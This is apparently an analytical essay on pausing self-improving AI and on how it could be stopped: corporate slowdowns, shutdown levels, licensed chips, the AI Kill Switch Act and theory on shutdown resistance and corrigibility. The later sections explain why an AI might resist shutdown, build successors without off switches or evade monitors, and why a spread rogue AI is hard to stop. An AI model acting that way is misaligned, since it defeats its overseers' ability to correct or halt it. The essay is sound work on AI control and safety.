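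Amodei proposed three steps in September. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He thought they would sometimes need legal help from governments to do this. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He stressed that this did not mean they would stop training models. Anthropic committed to the first step at once and had begun working with evaluators by the time of his second essay in November.

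Evaluators inside a company could make its promise to slow down much more credible, because rivals would no longer have to take the company's word for it. But evaluators can only vouch for companies that let them in, so the part of q that comes from secretive or foreign developers would remain.

In November Amodei asked for legislation to make his proposed wait of 60 to 90 days compulsory. Anthropic also began its own policy of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. This delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

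In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After the second essay, he decided that 85 would have been more accurate. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that a takeoff would run through six more generations of Claude, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

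Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose a company produces a new frontier model every 90 days, and all research stops during the wait. A 14-day wait would lengthen each round to 104 days and reduce the number of rounds per year by about 13 per cent. A wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce it by 40 to 50 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, since people and older models would keep working.

But a fixed wait becomes more effective as the rounds get shorter. If AI reduced each round to ten days, the same 14-day wait would cut the number of rounds by more than half. It would also set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, and growth can become nearly vertical only if there is no such minimum. The wait would matter most in the fast takeoff that Häggström fears, if Anthropic kept to it when delay hurt it most and its rivals had a similar wait.

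Chalmers suggested a similar restraint in 2010, which he called a "cautious intelligence explosion". Designers would give each generation of AI a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could study it before deciding whether to continue. He described the method as very far from foolproof. Amodei's version restrains the company instead of shaping the system's motives, which makes it easier to check but also to abandon.

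### Critics of a slowdown

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Stokel-Walker in June that a pause was "literally impossible". Leaving China aside, he said, Elon Musk would never slow down. Three months later, Hall reports, Musk and Altman both publicly backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. Musk was evidently more willing to endorse a slowdown than Giansiracusa expected. But the prediction was about what Musk would do, and endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out, so Giansiracusa may still be right.

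Other critics doubted Anthropic's motives. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, said the company wanted people to talk about "an option they don't actually plan to take" and linked its call for a slowdown to the coming share sale. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could lead to a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He objected to letting the industry police itself.

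Anthropic announced its 14-day wait and six-week delay after the November share sale, by which time it no longer needed to impress buyers of its first shares. So it did take up a small version of the option. This is mild evidence against Marcus's view, and it would be stronger if the delay had visibly hurt the company.

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, complained that Anthropic warned of catastrophe and then raced ahead anyway, saying "you want the government to save us from... you". The inconsistency may be less damning than it sounds, because a company that believes nearly all of the risk would remain if it stopped alone has reason to keep going while calling for a rule that stops everyone. But a company that only wanted publicity, or wanted to keep its rivals behind, would say the same things, so its statements can't establish whether it is sincere. Its response to an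 agreement that outsiders could verify and that did not preserve its lead would be better evidence.

An agreement between competitors also raises a legal problem. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies, alleging that their leaders had colluded when they publicly supported slowing down. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The subscribers' complaint is almost the opposite of Marcus's, because they object that the companies really are slowing down together. Whatever the suit's merits, a company that fears such lawsuits has another reason, or at least another excuse, not to coordinate.

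### Developers who publish their weights

Even if the leading American companies all paused, the developers of open-weight models might not. These developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the strongest American models.

This lag limits how long the leaders could usefully pause alone. Suppose the lag is six months and the followers keep up their usual pace. During the first six months of a pause, the followers would only be catching up to the leaders, so the most capable models would get no better. If the pause lasted a year, the followers would be ahead for the second half of it. The leaders would then have exchanged their own risks for those of developers they cannot influence, which is how q comes to exceed p.

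The lag would also shrink if the followers automated their own research. At three times today's pace, they would cover six months of progress in two months. But followers who learn partly by imitating the leaders' newest models would slow down once there was nothing new to imitate, so they may take somewhat longer than the lag to catch up.

An open-weight developer's promise to pause would be useful because it would delay the next model. It would have much less effect on models already published, which other people can still run or train further.

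## What it takes to switch off a large AI system

A large model runs as many copies at once, spread over many computers, so somebody has to reach all of them to stop it. Mark Nitzberg told Hall that a factory has one big switch that shuts off all the machines, but that for AI such a switch is "more of an aspiration than a reality". People can stop a system at several levels, but stopping it at any one of them leaves something running.

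| What someone stops | Who can do it | What ends | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| A session | The user, the customer or the developer | One conversation or task | Every other session |
| An account | The customer's administrator or the developer | One customer's use | Everyone else's use |
| All hosted copies of a model | The developer | Use of that model on servers the developer controls | Other models, and copies that other people hold |
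| A training run | The developer | Work on the next model | Finished models, including those doing research |
| A data centre | Its operator, or whoever controls its power | Everything in the building | Copies in other buildings |
| Chips that need a licence | Whoever issues the licences | All work on those chips | Chips without the mechanism |

### Sessions, models and buildings

Companies already sell tools for the lowest levels. Axios describes a product called Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. It also blocks the agent's credentials, which is sensible because other programs the agent started may still be running under them after its session ends. MuleSoft promises that the shutdown holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is the vendor's own claim.

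The best test so far of switching off a whole model came on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained that the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported a day later that it had done so.

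A developer can withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people within about a day, even when it thinks the reason is poor. Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the administration had first tried and failed to persuade the company to pause the release.

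The shutdown went further than the order required, since American customers also lost access. But the order, as Anthropic described it, did not forbid the company's American employees from running the models. If either model had been helping to build its successor, American researchers could lawfully have continued that work.

Stopping a training run keeps the next model from improving, but the current model can go on writing code and proposing experiments. If the developer instead stops all copies of the current model, it loses its automated researchers, but people can still finish the training run. To interrupt the loop completely, the developer must stop both, along with any older model that could take over the research. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) makes a similar distinction between limits on training, inference (running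 a finished model) and post-training (training a finished model further). Restricting new training runs does little about a dangerous model that already exists.

A data centre is the crudest target and probably the most dependable. Michael Vermeer, the RAND researcher, told Hall that cutting the servers' power or their network connection may be enough. Without a network connection, a model can keep computing but cannot reach anything outside. Barnett and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want governments to be able to halt AI worldwide, rate controls at data centres as highly ready, meaning that they face no technological hurdle. In practice, however, a developer that rents its computers needs the owner's help, and a power cut also stops the work of every other customer in the building.

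### Chips that stop without permission

All these methods require someone to send a stop signal to a known place. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send one to shielded, offline chips in an unknown location. The proposed solution is a dead man's switch, which stops a chip unless permission keeps arriving. Nitzberg described the same idea to Hall as a message that must arrive every minute.

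Petrie's design puts thousands of small security circuits in each chip. Permission works as follows:

1. A circuit generates a random number that it has never used before, and the chip's owner passes it to whoever authorises the chip.
2. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a secret key.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
4. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the circuit blocks the part of the chip that it controls.

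Each licence works with only one random number, so the owner cannot reuse old licences. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a stolen chip is useless without a new licence.

The large number of circuits helps with security because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the parts of the chip that the circuits control. Normally an attacker needs to succeed only once. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use 400 million, only 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

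A chip keeps running until its licence expires. Petrie suggests making licences last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't shut down legitimate work. If AI progress were running at ten times today's pace, a chip with three days left on its licence could contribute to a month's worth of progress at today's pace before it stopped. Nitzberg's one-minute signal would avoid this delay, but a brief fault in the signal would stop every chip that depended on it.

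The switch can also shut down more than its target. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes an earlier design, meant only to enable or disable chips, not to control what they do. An authority that used it to stop a dangerous model would also stop any hospital software running on the same chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a more selective version, in which each licence permits a limited amount of computation. Training runs above a certain size would then need repeated approval, and a government could pause them by refusing to renew their licences.

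Someone must also hold the keys. Petrie leaves open who, but mentions national regulators and countries that have signed an agreement. A thief could use the keys to issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie would therefore keep backups in several places and require several independent parties to cooperate to use the keys. The shared control makes theft harder, but it might let one party block a licence that the others want to issue.

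None of this would help much if the decision to stop came tomorrow. Petrie's circuits would go into future chips, while the chips already in data centres would keep working without them. The 2024 design relied instead on a change to firmware, the software built into a chip, and its designers hoped this change could reach chips already sold. But Petrie now warns that a sophisticated physical attack might defeat it at a single weak point. Barnett and colleagues give chip-based controls their lowest rating, which means not even a working prototype exists. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank that proposed licensed chips in 2024, was more positive. According to Axios, it thought versions of the technology existed but needed hardening against attempts to get around them.

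### Why a global cut-off is so much harder

Vermeer told Hall that a local off switch is "probably technically trivial", since "you literally unplug a cable". He called doing the same worldwide "an almost impossible thing to do". He thought local measures could be enough for the incidents so far. Such measures work when responders know where every copy is and have authority over each place, and both become less likely as copies spread.

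Developers already can't switch off some copies of their models. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no "kill switch" for its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, and could neither see nor control their use, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). These copies run on classified military networks, Newsday reported. Anthropic had an interest in making this argument, because the Pentagon had called it a supply chain risk and a company that can't interfere with its product looks less risky. But the claim is plausible, since a military is unlikely to want a supplier to be able to switch off its software. The Pentagon could presumably stop these copies itself, so shutting down every copy would require the agreement of both the Pentagon and Anthropic.

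Released weights are a worse problem, because nobody has a list of who holds them. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and its developer persuades 99 per cent of them to delete it, a hundred copies remain, and any of those hundred people can share the model again. Barnett and colleagues conclude that limiting the release of weights is essential to most plans for a halt. Without such limits, authorities might have to monitor ordinary consumers' computers, which they also rate as barely feasible at present. However, the largest models need a lot of expensive hardware. Many people who hold the weights could not run enough copies to do serious AI research, and control of the large data centres would still restrict those who could.

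*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three desperate measures the United States could take alone and at short notice if a catastrophically dangerous AI had already spread around the world.

The first is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The effect is very uncertain, because buildings weaken the pulse and large data centres may be especially well protected. Damage to power grids could hurt people more than the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate.

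Shutting down the internet would be less violent but hardly easier. It has more than a thousand exchange points, where networks meet, and over 600 undersea cables, active or planned. Vermeer judged it physically impossible to disconnect everything quickly enough to be useful. Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses might be more feasible, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are based in the United States. But most lookups would keep working for up to a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove every copy without using the internet to coordinate.

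The third measure is to release other software against the rogue system, either to use up the computing power it needs or to hunt it down. Vermeer considers this speculative and warns that such software might also get out of control. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably and that preventing the situation is far more important.

In a RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. Across four runs of the scenario, many participants were similarly pessimistic, thinking that an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI was responsible, because it had spread so widely. Participants also wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself, so they could have lost valuable time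 identifying the attacker.

Both studies assume that the system has already spread, or is about to, so they are poor evidence about how likely it is to spread. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and thought they would probably be better whenever people could identify specific targets. A self-improving model that exists only on its developer's servers is such a target. The chance of stopping it falls sharply once a working copy of its weights exists elsewhere, whether the developer published them, a customer received them or somebody stole them.

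### What makes a system hard to unplug

A system can be hard to stop even if people have kept track of it. The forum essay *Can't we just unplug it?* grew out of a discussion with British Foreign Office officials who had asked that question. It lists six properties that make unplugging difficult: rapid gains in power, gains or aims that people fail to notice, robustness, dependence, defence and expansion. Enough of any one can make a system very hard to stop.

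People already depend on large AI systems. Switching off a service also damages the valuable things that rely on it, so the people who would suffer have a reason to object. The essay predicted that dependence would cause trouble before the other properties did, and that emotional attachment to AI might matter as much as economic need. The June shutdown did limited damage because Anthropic's other models still worked. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Claude Opus 4.8 remained available, so customers could switch to it. They would have no such alternative if a fault affected all of a developer's models, or if the dangerous model was the most capable one and the only one that could do their work.

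Engineers also work hard to ensure that no single failure can stop an online service. If one data centre loses power, another can take over. An outsider therefore couldn't shut down the service by pulling one cable, but the company that controls all the data centres might still be able to. Anthropic's systems were presumably built to survive many kinds of accident, yet the company deliberately turned off two models.

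AI models already spread in a limited way, since software is easy to copy and people copy open-weight models. A system that copied itself would be harder to switch off, because removing one copy would achieve little while others were making more.

Rapid gains and failures to notice them are both problems to some extent today. Under the estimates of the software loop discussed earlier, people would probably have months to react, but they might miss some of the signs because AI now does so much of the work. The essay recommends anticipating rapid gains and building cautiously rather than relying on faster ways to shut down servers, which it considers only a minor help.

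Defence can include weapons, cyberattacks, laws and public sympathy. For now, legal defences are mostly available to companies. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's decision in court, and a developer could likewise challenge an order to stop its model. In June, however, Anthropic complied before arguing its case.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The government improvised its June order from export law, which mainly controls what leaves the country. Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of export controls of this kind, and Just Security noted that the government had not published it. Six weeks later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, which would give the Department of Homeland Security a specific power to shut AI systems down.

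The bill defines a covered technology as an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. It defines a covered entity as a company that operates such a technology, offers it to third parties through a hosted or similar service, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial projects are exempt.

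Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to require these companies to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving essential services to an earlier version. This last step could make a shutdown much less disruptive for people who depend on the system.

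The power to issue orders begins with a "covered incident", which a company must report within 15 days of learning about it. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
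- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining access to its own weights without permission

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults, or other structured testing.

After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the secretary of homeland security may determine that an incident has occurred. The department may then order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company must keep the weights and records, warn its users where practicable and confirm that it has complied, and the department checks that it has. Keeping the weights lets investigators study the system and the company restart it later, but someone could still steal them.

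Appeals would not delay a shutdown. A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and must obey in the meantime. The department then has five days to answer, and if it doesn't, the request counts as refused. The company can also appeal to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

The ordinary penalty is up to $2 million a day, rising to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Even at the higher rate, the fines would take 2,500 days, or nearly seven years, to reach the $50 billion used earlier as an illustrative cost of stopping. A very valuable company might find it cheaper to pay. The attorney general could also ask a court to intervene, which is probably the more serious threat.

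### Systems that nobody outside can use

The bill's tests of revenue and third-party access make it unclear whether it would cover a system that improves itself inside a company. The bill uses those tests to define a covered entity, but it defines a covered technology only by computing costs. A company that qualifies by selling one model might therefore have to be able to shut down a stronger model that it does not release.

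Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) interprets the bill more narrowly, as covering only systems offered to third parties. On that reading, a model used only to help build its successor would never be covered. A model that went on sale in January 2027 would be covered from January 2028 at the earliest, because the revenue test is based on the previous year's revenue.

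On either reading, a company could train a very powerful model and remain outside the law by selling nothing. The department might be able to close this gap, since the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

The required abilities do not specifically include stopping a training run. Stopping inference would still disable a company's automated researchers, which is much of what a halt needs to do. But people could keep training the next model unless the department interpreted "shut down" to include training.

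More importantly, self-improvement is not a covered incident, so the department would have no grounds to issue an order against a system that sped up research enormously while obeying every instruction.

The bill might not have covered even the two cases that prompted it. Lieu's office says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addresses the problems behind both the June shutdown and the break-in at Hugging Face. But the government worried in June that people could get around a model's safeguards, which is not clearly any of the four kinds of incident. Broadband Breakfast observes that the break-in began during an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the exemption for testing might apply. The department could reply that red-teaming must take place "in a controlled environment", and that the exemption ended when the agents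 left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the exemption still applied.

### Existing laws and the bill's prospects

Lieu's office says that no current rule requires developers of the most powerful models to keep a working ability to intervene. California and New York do require them to report serious incidents. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown before they began training a model costing more than $100 million. The shutdown would have included the training itself, and the requirement would have applied regardless of a developer's revenue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

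Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. This rule mostly covers systems other than general-purpose models. For those models, the European Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that fails to comply. Withdrawal and recall take a product off the market, so they are poorly suited to a model that was never put on it.

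The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026. House Democrats had just elected Lieu chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before the session ended. If it doesn't, the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January, when Democrats take control of the House.

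## Why a system might resist being stopped, and why it might not

A law can require a company to keep a working off switch, but the switch won't help if the system prevents people from using it. A system could have a reason to do so even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival, because it can't finish its task once it is shut off. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Writers often speak of what such a system wants or prefers. These words are shorthand for what the system reliably acts to bring about, and they don't imply that it has feelings.

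### The argument from instrumental convergence

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that even AI systems with harmless goals would develop some dangerous tendencies. A system that pursues a goal will tend to improve itself, protect its goal from modification, protect itself from harm and acquire resources, because all of these help with almost any goal. Omohundro called these tendencies drives because they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The same reasoning predicts that a capable system would both improve itself and resist being stopped.

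Bostrom gave the general idea its usual form in 2012. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals give an agent the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, breaks the case for resistance into three steps:

1. For a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent has a better chance of achieving its goal if it preserves itself.
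2. So agents with those goals are likely to pursue self-preservation in those situations.
3. So they are likely to avoid being shut down.

The opening premise is hard to dispute for goals such as fetching coffee or curing cancer, but it fails when the agent has already achieved its goal or when a shutdown would serve that goal. The argument also assumes that the agent knows people can switch it off and is able to interfere. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thornley (2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that doesn't know about its off switch and can't do anything about it, so people alone decide whether it stops.

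Even if staying switched on would help an agent reach one of its goals, it may not resist being switched off, because it may have other goals. A household robot might aim both to fetch coffee and to respect its owner's wishes. Staying on against the owner's orders would serve the first aim and defeat the second. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects an agent to preserve itself must therefore show that doing so serves its goals taken together, which depends on what the goals are and how much weight each has.

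Thorstad is mainly interested in existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. The argument supports fears of such a catastrophe only if agents would avoid shutdown even when continuing to run would cause it. But a catastrophe would ruin many goals, including any that involve people's welfare. An agent would resist shutdown in such a case only if it cared little about people or if its other goals outweighed that concern, and instrumental convergence doesn't show that either is likely.

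Omohundro's qualification is compatible with this objection, since a concern for people could counteract the drive. The disagreement is about how reliably developers can instil that concern.

### Thornley's theorem

Thornley's paper replaces the informal argument with proofs. In the simplest case, an agent has a shutdown button and can do one of three things:

- leave the button alone, so that people press it with some probability
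- try to prevent the pressing, which lowers that probability
- try to cause the pressing, which raises it

If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down at once. The agent's choice changes the odds of this and nothing else about what follows. Thornley then makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on which other options it has.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and judges each action by what it expects to follow.
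- It does not mind having tampered with the button, and cares only about the rest of what happens.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it does not mind exchanging some chance of one for the same chance of the other.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- If it prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.

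Thornley proves that an agent of this kind will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. If it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it will reliably try to cause one. In the proof, the three actions differ only in how likely they make a press. The agent does not mind having tampered with the button, so it values being left running equally whether or not it tampered, and it chooses the action with the best odds of the outcome it prefers.

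Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that people will press the shutdown button, and the agent can lower this to 10 per cent or raise it to 90. If the agent values continuing at 10 and shutting down at 4, its expected value is 7 if it leaves the button alone, 9.4 if it lowers the chance and 4.6 if it raises it. The agent would lower the chance even if it valued shutting down at 9.99, because interfering carries no penalty in this setting.

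The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but a second theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely be like this. For example, an agent might discover zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If its preferences are also complete, it either prefers one of any two outcomes or values them exactly equally. Each short run can then tie with at most one long run. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run, at most six are ties, so in at least 30 the agent has a reason to care whether someone presses the button.

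In practice, interfering with a shutdown button takes time and computing power, which might discourage an agent. Thornley's third theorem shows that a patient agent will sometimes interfere anyway. If the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now, it will give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. Making the agent less patient reduces how much it will give up but also makes it less useful, since most worthwhile work requires some patience.

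Thornley does not conclude that resistance is inevitable. Thornley intends the proofs to guide designers, who can be sure that an agent will leave the button alone only if the agent violates at least one of the assumptions. In an initial survey, Thornley found no assumption that engineers could clearly train a useful agent to violate while keeping it safe.

### Thorstad's replies and the defenders' answers

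The easiest assumption to challenge is that the agent does not mind having tampered with the button. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but would rather drop it if its owner tells it to. Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop, so Thorstad adds an earlier step in which people can ask it to.

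An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes may obey the request for that reason alone. It is not indifferent between obeying and defying people, even if everything else turns out the same, so it violates Thornley's assumption and the theorem does not apply to it.

A request to shut down is also evidence of danger. Suppose an agent thinks continuing has a 99.9 per cent chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster worth −1,000. The expected value of continuing is about 9, compared with 0 for shutting down. If an urgent request from people raises the agent's estimate of the chance of disaster to 2 per cent, the expected value of continuing falls to about −10. The agent now prefers to stop, and it can do so while satisfying all of Thornley's assumptions.

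Thorstad also thinks defenders exaggerate what follows from imperfect obedience. Thornley argues that developers may find it hard to build AI that always does what people want. But Thorstad sees a big difference between a system that sometimes disobeys and one that would cause a catastrophe after people had emphatically warned it not to.

Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They assume that training determines a system's behaviour only in the situations it covers, and that every pattern of behaviour consistent with the training is equally likely elsewhere. In an unfamiliar situation with one way to shut down and many ways to carry on, the system carries on in most of the possible patterns. Thorstad replies that, by this reasoning, a system that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be no more likely to walk away from an unattended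 albino snake than to steal it. Real models apply what they have learned to new cases much more reliably than that.

Defenders can answer that reliable behaviour in most new cases is not enough. Thornley (2024) considers training an agent to dislike tampering with the button and finds two weaknesses, which also bear on Thorstad's hope that an agent would respect people's wishes. First, the aversion may be too narrow. Engineers can train against every form of interference they think of, but an agent might also use misleading arguments, promises or threats, and nobody can yet tell whether it has learned a general rule or only a list of forbidden acts. Second, the aversion may be too weak. If an agent loses 50 points by its own measure when it disobeys, it will obey whenever disobeying would gain it only 10, perhaps throughout its training, and disobey when it first has a chance to gain 500.

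A request to stop also fails as a warning if the system understands the danger but doesn't care about it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that a system may learn that its makers intended it to have a different goal and still try to stop them from correcting it, because it judges the correction by its current goal and counts it as a loss. Such a system could treat an urgent request as strong evidence that people expect harm, and still carry on.

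Thorstad is right that neither instrumental convergence nor Thornley's theorem settles what AI systems will care about. But Thorstad applies these replies to cases where carrying on would plainly lead to catastrophe, and they work best there. Creators who want to interrupt self-improvement need the system to stop much earlier. At that stage they have little to go on beyond rapid improvement and a suspicion, so even a well-meaning system might conclude that they were mistaken.

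### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a well-meaning machine would let a person overrule it. In the game, a robot wants whatever is best for a person but is not sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, so that the person can switch it off. If the robot is switched off, the outcome is worth 0 to the person.

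Suppose the action is worth +10 with a probability of 0.7 and −20 with a probability of 0.3. Acting immediately has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1. If the robot waits and the person always judges correctly, she allows the action only when it is good, so waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot gains 6 by deferring, which is the expected harm she prevents.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

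0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.3 × e × (−20) = 7 − 13e.

This falls to 1, the value of acting immediately, when e is 6/13, or about 0.46. A robot this unsure about the action should therefore defer even to someone whose judgement is only slightly better than a coin toss. If it becomes more confident that the action is good, it should tolerate much less error.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect overseer | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
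|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain whether an action is good or bad gains nothing by deferring to the person, because her decision gives it no new information. Suppose the robot is certain the action is good. If she always decides correctly, she allows it and the robot gets the same 10 as before. If she might be wrong, deferring only adds a risk that she will stop a good action. A robot certain that the action is bad doesn't need to defer either, since it can switch itself off.

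A machine sometimes should not let people switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the child an off switch. But a self-improving system might come to treat its creators in a similar way. It may become more confident as it learns more about what people want, and its creators may make more mistakes as its work becomes harder to understand. At 99 per cent confidence, it would defer only to people who judge its proposals correctly more than 98 per cent of the time.

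Designers can't solve this by making the system doubt itself more than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excessive uncertainty makes a robot less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. They also assume the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision about the switch. If it has other sources of information, it might disable the switch, investigate for itself and then decide.

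Uncertainty also has to be about the right thing. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI built to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whose makers assume they can correct it by telling it they are dissatisfied. The AI might be very unsure whether opiates or stimulants make people more satisfied, and eager to find out, but it would still resist being switched off because that would stop it from drugging people.

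### Passing the disposition on to successors

A system that accepts its own shutdown could still build a successor that does not. Soares and colleagues therefore require a corrigible system to preserve people's ability to stop it even as it modifies itself, and to create other agents only if they are corrigible too.

Obedience alone does not guarantee that a shutdown button will stop everything an AI has started. Suppose an AI's goals require it to shut down when someone presses its button but do not mention any other system. It could build a successor without a button, shut down promptly when told to, and leave the successor running. It might do this so that the successor could finish its work. *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, therefore aims for a switch that an AI wants to preserve even when it can modify itself.

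Designers might try to penalise an agent for building successors without shutdown buttons. Soares and colleagues think such penalties would encourage the agent to look for successors that the rule failed to cover. They compare adding these penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They would rather build a system that has no incentive to get around its makers, but in 2015 they did not know how.

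Even a reliable method of inheritance could fail over many generations. If each system has a 99 per cent chance of passing on its willingness to stop, and that willingness never returns once lost, the chance that it survives ten generations is about 90 per cent. If each generation is 10 per cent more capable than the last, capability takes 49 generations to rise a hundredfold, and the chance that the willingness survives them all is 61 per cent. These figures are illustrative and assume that failures are independent, but failures in different generations might share a cause.

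Every successor that people may need to stop must be disposed to allow it, but it does not have to inherit that disposition from the previous system. Developers can train and test each new model themselves and repair a failure before it spreads. That protection weakens as AI takes over the training and testing, because a system that has lost the disposition might then be responsible for restoring it.

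### Would an AI fear its own successors?

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself would often choose not to, for the same reasons that people fear advanced AI. A more capable successor might have different goals and enough power to displace it. Good's selfish machine and Chalmers's disinclined AI+ had a similar motive, but Salib examines whether an AI could overcome it.

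Giving the successor the same instructions would not ensure that it had the same values. Salib imagines an AI that people trained to make paper clips by rewarding it for bending metal. It may come to value the bending more than the paper clips. If it then rewards a successor for making paper clips, the successor might discover that casting them is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but the original would regard it as a failure and a competitor for metal.

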